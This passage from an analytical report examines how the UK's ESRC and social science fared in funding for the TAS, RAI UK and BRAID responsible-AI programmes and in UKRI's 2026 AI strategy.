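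None of the published accounts of the two projects mentions new ESRC funding. For the economic project, The Productivity Institute names RAI UK and EPSRC as the funders, and the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Responsible and trustworthy AI* names RAI UK and UKRI.

It is less clear whether ESRC funded Public Voices. Oman credits RAI UK and EPSRC, and lists both the EPSRC grant that supports RAI UK as a whole and an ESRC grant that belongs to the Digital Good Network, one of the collaborators. The UCL team lists the same two grants as funding for its survey of AI researchers. The network's ESRC grant may therefore have covered some staff time or other costs. ESRC had already awarded that money for the network's general work, though, and the grant numbers don't show how much of it went to Public Voices.

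ESRC's most visible contribution was therefore indirect. It had supported a network on digital society and an institute on productivity for years, and UKRI could turn to both when it wanted work on AI done quickly.

### BRAID

Public Voices does name AHRC as a funder, through BRAID. AHRC started this programme under the name "Enabling a responsible ecosystem". BRAID's directors are Shannon Vallor, the philosopher who led Making Systems Answer, and Ewa Luger, who studies how people deal with data and AI. AHRC wanted to bring the arts and humanities into decisions about AI, and to connect researchers with the companies, regulators and public bodies that make those decisions.

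The programme was much smaller at first. AI in the Street, one of its early projects, describes it as lasting three years. In February 2024 AHRC added £7.6 million for a second phase, according to UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations*. The total is now £15.9 million, which leaves about £8.3 million for everything else. The end date has also moved. Design Informatics, the Edinburgh centre where BRAID is based, gives November 2028, while UKRI now gives May 2029.

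AHRC spent £2.2 million of the money on ten six-month scoping projects, which began in February 2024, to work out what responsible AI would involve in settings such as schools, policing and museums. It has also awarded 25 fellowships, in which a researcher works on a current problem with an organisation such as Microsoft, the BBC or Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England. Larger three-year "demonstrator" projects started in January 2025, each testing a way of making AI more responsible in one setting. BRAID also commissioned seven artworks for an exhibition in Edinburgh in August 2025.

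ESRC has no formal part in any of this: the partners that UKRI lists are AHRC, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the BBC.

### Social science inside BRAID

BRAID still includes social science. UKRI says the programme aims to integrate "arts, humanities and social science research" into work on responsible AI, although its more detailed list of aims mentions only the arts and humanities. Design Informatics lists social science among the team's areas of expertise, along with philosophy, law, design and journalism.

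ESRC could plausibly have funded any of three scoping projects, since they concern public attitudes, work and policing. Noortje Marres at the University of Warwick led AI in the Street, which compared how people encounter AI through automated vehicles and surveillance equipment with the principles that experts write down. David Leslie's team at Queen Mary University of London worked with people in creative jobs on a method for assessing how generative AI affects their rights and working conditions. Marion Oswald studied the committee that advises West Midlands Police on data ethics, shortly before she began leading the PROBabLE Futures keystone for RAI UK.

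The fellowships allow the same kind of research, because a fellow who spends months with a regulator or broadcaster can observe how its staff make decisions about AI. UKRI does not give the fellows' disciplines in its account of the programme, so it is unclear how many of them are social scientists.

BRAID has also supported Public Voices, according to two of those involved. The University of Sheffield's film about the project, *Public Voices in AI*, credits RAI UK and AHRC's BRAID as the funders, as does *Public Voices in AI webinar series* (Davies, 2025), written by the project lead for the advisory panel. Neither gives an amount. A contribution of about £100,000 would explain the difference between UKRI's first figure for the project and Sheffield's, but that is a guess. Oman does not include BRAID in her list of funders.

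The programmes also shared people and events. Oman worked on FRAIM, a BRAID scoping project about how organisations put responsible AI into practice. In July 2025 the FRAIM team and Sheffield City Council held a workshop on AI in local government. Researchers from Public Voices presented their work there, according to FRAIM's *project outputs*. AHRC's programme thus helped pay for a project that an ESRC-funded network led, and gave it an audience in local government after the project's funding had ended.

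## Does social science get a fair share of the money?

UKRI does not appear to have published social science's share of TAS, RAI UK or BRAID. A few grants can be compared with the programme totals, but for RAI UK this gives a share of anywhere from 2% to about a third, depending on which projects count as social science.

### What can be counted

The 2021 call on responsibility offered £3 million. That is about 9% of the £33 million programme total in the University of Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub*. For RAI UK, the total is the £35 million that RAI UK itself gives:

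| Projects counted as social science | Amount | Share of RAI UK |
|---|---|---|
| Public Voices in AI | £0.75 million | 2% |
| Both satellites | £1.4 million | 4% |
| Both satellites and PROBabLE Futures | £4.8 million | 14% |
| Both satellites and all three keystones | £11.9 million | 34% |

The last row counts too much as social science, because much of the keystone money pays for computer science. But even that row leaves out the social scientists in RAI UK's leadership and its smaller projects. Some of the amounts may be full economic costs and others only the 80% that UKRI pays, so each percentage could be wrong by about a fifth.

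The 9% for TAS is no better as a measure of social science. Making Systems Answer, for instance, drew mostly on philosophy and informatics. Social scientists also worked in parts of TAS that the call did not fund. Lancaster University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Security Node* lists psychology, sociology and computer science among its disciplines. The hub funded a project on autonomous systems with disabled young people, led by Lauren White, who told the Living With AI Podcast that she lectures in social research methods at Sheffield.

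Adding up grants by council would not help either. The University of Nottingham's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS)* calls the hub "EPSRC funded", although the programme's money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund. Anyone who relied on that label would credit ESRC with nothing and would miss the social scientists whom the hub employed. EPSRC also pays for a good deal of social research in its own right. Wilsdon, Weber-Boer and colleagues, in *Reimagining the Recipe for Research & Innovation*, found that it had awarded most of the funding for legal research on digital health technologies. (They count law as a social science.)

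UKRI says its new cross-disciplinary approach makes it impossible to break down most of its spending by council. ESRC's own council, a board made up mostly of outside members, has asked for a breakdown of ESRC's grants. *ESRC Council Meeting Minutes 07.05.26* (Kirby, 2026) also records a suggestion that members look at spending across UKRI. Members noted that UKRI's public database, Gateway to Research, already contains the grants but does not make the overall pattern obvious. ESRC agreed to give them a full list of projects sorted by theme. The council also planned a regular item on social science in UKRI's priority programmes, which suggests its members did not have that information either.

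### What would a fair share be?

The responsibility call's 9% is higher than ESRC's share of two broader budgets. ESRC had about 4.5% of the money that DSIT allocated to the seven research councils in 2025/26. For the four years from 2026/27, it has £281 million of the £3.34 billion for applicant-led research, or 8.4%.

The comparison is less favourable when limited to the three research councils behind the RAI UK call. They had £833 million between them in 2025/26, of which ESRC had 15%. The two satellites account for 4% of RAI UK's funding, far below ESRC's share, but adding PROBabLE Futures brings the figure to 14%.

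None of these measures is enough to decide what share is fair. Existing budgets result from the past decisions that critics dispute. Engineering can also cost more than social science, because laboratories and computing are expensive. On the other hand, both programmes studied whether people could trust and safely use new machines. EPSRC told applicants for the TAS nodes that engineers could not answer this alone, so there is a case for giving social science more than its usual share.

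### The case for more money and an earlier start

Wilsdon and colleagues wrote for the Academy of Social Sciences, which campaigns for these disciplines. They argue that funders risk treating social science as "an add-on or afterthought" to science and engineering. They criticise projects in which engineers develop a technology and then ask social scientists to find its ethical, legal or social problems. They want social scientists to help shape the research from the start.

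They base their argument about timing on what they call lock-in. A technology tends to settle into one line of development before anyone has good evidence of its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it may be too late to change direction. An economist who joins at that stage can measure the damage but has little chance of changing the design.

Wilsdon and colleagues counted publications from 2012 to 2022 to show what social scientists can contribute. British researchers produced 7.9% of the world's social science papers on autonomous systems, AI and ethics, about twice the country's usual 4% share of publications. British law papers on the subject were especially influential, with about 2.6 times the worldwide average number of citations. About 3% of publications from science and engineering grants reached British policy documents, compared with 6% from social science grants and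 7.5% from grants that combined the two.

These results show that British social science in this field is strong and useful to government, but not that it is short of money. They could even suggest that it does well with its current funding. The 7.5% is the most relevant figure because it supports funding mixed teams, although policymakers may already have been more interested in the topics those teams chose.

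The team's main funding proposal is that UKRI spend more on interdisciplinary research and training, with ESRC at the centre. That would reverse the arrangement in TAS and RAI UK, where EPSRC was at the centre and ESRC was named on the funding calls.

ESRC's council has also discussed the problem of timing. In November 2023 Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), told the council how ARIA funds ambitious, high-risk research. The minutes (ESRC, 2024) record a discussion of technologies that had failed after being developed with little social science. Members wanted a systematic way to include social science at every stage of ARIA's programmes, and thought social scientists could help programme directors "ask the right questions". The minutes do not name the failed technologies, so readers cannot check from them whether social science would have prevented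 the failures. The discussion was about ARIA's programmes, and ARIA is separate from UKRI.

More recently, the council has worried about UKRI's new programmes for the government's Industrial Strategy, which picks out eight sectors for growth, including digital and technologies, where UKRI places AI. Kirby recorded in *ESRC Council Meeting Minutes 20.11.25* (2026) that members were concerned about what the strategy left out, including the public sector. Stian Westlake, ESRC's executive chair, replied that there would be a category for research outside the eight sectors, and that it was important to include social science in all eight.

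In February 2026 members raised their concern with Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive. According to *ESRC Council Meeting Minutes 26.02.26* (Kirby, 2026), he said that social science should support every sector and that he wanted fully integrated programmes, rather than ones in which other councils merely bid for a few projects. Members welcomed this and asked him to say so publicly. They also stressed that it was important to be "at the table" and for social scientists to join the debate about AI and the disruption it may cause. Jen Gold, ESRC's director of research, said that UKRI had deliberately put representatives of several councils on the programme boards, but that much of the money was already committed, so large new sums would come only later.

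Wilsdon and colleagues do not object to ESRC's share of TAS, RAI UK or BRAID, and the minutes of these meetings record no objection to it. The argument in both sources is about British research funding in general, so it applies to the three programmes only to the extent that they follow the same pattern.

### Why a bigger ESRC share may not be the answer

Shared programmes can support social science on a scale that ESRC would struggle to match. One of ESRC's calls for research grants was for projects with a full economic cost of £350,000 to £1 million. PROBabLE Futures has £3.4 million. ESRC does fund larger centres, but it has to spread its budget across all of social science.

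The Strategic Priorities Fund is another example of how money that leaves ESRC's control can still go to social science. It also paid for The Productivity Institute, which later worked on RAI UK's economic satellite. Rosemberg and colleagues concluded that the fund had increased UKRI's spending on research into productivity and modern slavery, but they could not tell how much of that money these subjects would have received anyway.

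There is also a good reason to give engineers much of the funding. A bank cannot tell a customer why its software refused a loan if nobody has a reliable way to trace the decision, and interviewing more customers will not produce such a method. Wilsdon and colleagues accept that a focus on science and engineering is sound in some fields of technology. This justifies a large engineering budget but is not enough to determine its size.

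Slava Jankin, who directs the Centre for AI in Government at Birmingham, puts more of the responsibility on social scientists. He spoke in 2025 at a symposium that ESRC and the Academy of Social Sciences helped to organise. The University of Birmingham's *The social science agenda for the AI revolution* reports his argument that criticising AI after others have built it is no longer enough, and that social scientists should help to design it.

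Jankin's first example is causal inference, the methods used to work out whether one thing causes another. Suppose an AI system finds that people who attend a training course go on to earn more. The course may have helped them, or the people who signed up may have been more ambitious to begin with. A government deciding whether to pay for the course needs to know which, and economists have spent decades on problems like this. His other example is ethnography, in which researchers closely observe how people live and work. An ethnographer on the design team can spot a false assumption about the users before the engineers build it into the system.

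Jankin agrees with Wilsdon and colleagues that social scientists should be involved early, but his plan depends on training people to be fluent in both social science and computing. When ESRC's council discussed ESRC's programme on AI for the public good in July 2025, its members also valued social scientists who understand the technology, according to the minutes (ESRC, 2025). If more of these social scientists join technical teams, social science could gain influence while its share of the money becomes even harder to measure.

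### What happened under the Strategic Priorities Fund

The fund that paid for TAS is a test of these arguments because one of its aims was to increase research across disciplines. Of its programmes that issued calls, 90% encouraged applications from mixed disciplines and nearly half required them.

Rosemberg and colleagues scored papers on how varied their authors' disciplinary backgrounds were, with the world average set at 1. Papers from the fund's projects scored 1.35, compared with 1.10 for UKRI papers as a whole. The difference was statistically significant, based on 4,277 papers from the fund. However, 44% of the researchers had a record of highly multidisciplinary papers before they joined, so the fund may have attracted people who already worked this way as well as changing how others worked.

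The applications differed much less. About 46% of applications to the fund covered two or more fields of research, compared with 44% elsewhere in UKRI. With 2,892 applications to the fund, a gap that small could be due to chance. The two results are compatible because one is based on the fields named in proposals and the other on who wrote the papers. Assessors may also have favoured proposals from more varied teams.

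Neither measure shows how social science fared, because a chemist working with a doctor could raise both figures without involving a social scientist. The results also cover all 34 programmes, so they do not show whether TAS did better or worse than the rest.

The evaluation gives clearer support to neutral funding, which the councils said made them less concerned with their own shares. This may help to explain why there was no open dispute over TAS. But the lack of a dispute doesn't show that the shares are fair, especially when nobody publishes them.

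The people running the programmes also had trouble telling real partnerships from nominal ones. A proposal can describe a team as interdisciplinary before its members have worked out how to do anything together. RAI UK addressed this problem directly by requiring "joint activities" in its keystone projects. Some reviewers declined to assess proposals because they were not experts in every field covered, and large panels with the right mix of expertise found it harder to rank the applications. Rosemberg and colleagues recommend allowing more time to set up partnerships and to combine what each discipline knows. RAI UK offered little such time, because its money for all disciplines was due to run out after two years.

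### What the 2026 AI strategy offers social science

UKRI published its first AI strategy in February 2026 and plans to spend nearly £1.6 billion on AI over four years, including about £1.1 billion on research for government and social priorities and £450 million on support for companies. The yearly research budget will rise from £143 million to £397 million, the biggest increase of its kind, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*. Even a small share would matter to social scientists, since one per cent of the £1.6 billion is almost £16 million, about as much as the whole of BRAID.

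UKRI mentions neither ESRC nor social science in the strategy itself. It promises to invest "at scale" in mathematics, computer science and engineering. In the section on responsible AI, it offers to support technical research and "social measures for effective and responsible deployment", but does not explain what those measures are.

Several of the strategy's other aims would be hard to meet without social scientists. For example, UKRI wants research on how organisations adopt AI, and better evidence to guide regulation and public trust, which are close to the subjects of the two satellites. But the strategy gives no budget for any of its six priority areas, so readers cannot tell how much money such work will receive.

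AHRC is more visible than ESRC in UKRI's AI strategy. When UKRI announced the strategy, it pointed to BRAID fellows working inside government departments and regulators. UKRI says in its 2026/27 delivery plan that BRAID will train small and medium-sized companies in responsible AI. ESRC has no named role in UKRI's summary of how the strategy will begin. AHRC is the smaller council, but in BRAID it has its own responsible AI programme, to which UKRI can give new work.

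The first call under the new AI programme was narrower than those for TAS and RAI UK. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* offered up to £10 million for speculative research on explaining how AI systems work, with a deadline in October 2026. UKRI welcomed interdisciplinary teams, and the call covered how different audiences understand an explanation, which a psychologist could study. But UKRI would not fund projects that were mostly non-technical research, such as "purely social science, legal, policy or ethical studies".

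ESRC has the opposite rule for its own research grants, which require social science to make up more than half of the work. Projects mainly about people therefore have to compete for ESRC's money, while those mainly about the technology can apply to the much larger AI programme. In 2026/27, ESRC has £66 million for applicant-led research across all its subjects, less than half of what UKRI plans to spend on AI research.

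The explainable AI call is a pilot worth less than 1% of the AI budget. UKRI hopes to follow it with calls on other subjects, which could be broader. If those calls keep the same rule, social scientists will be able to join AI projects but will rarely set the main question.
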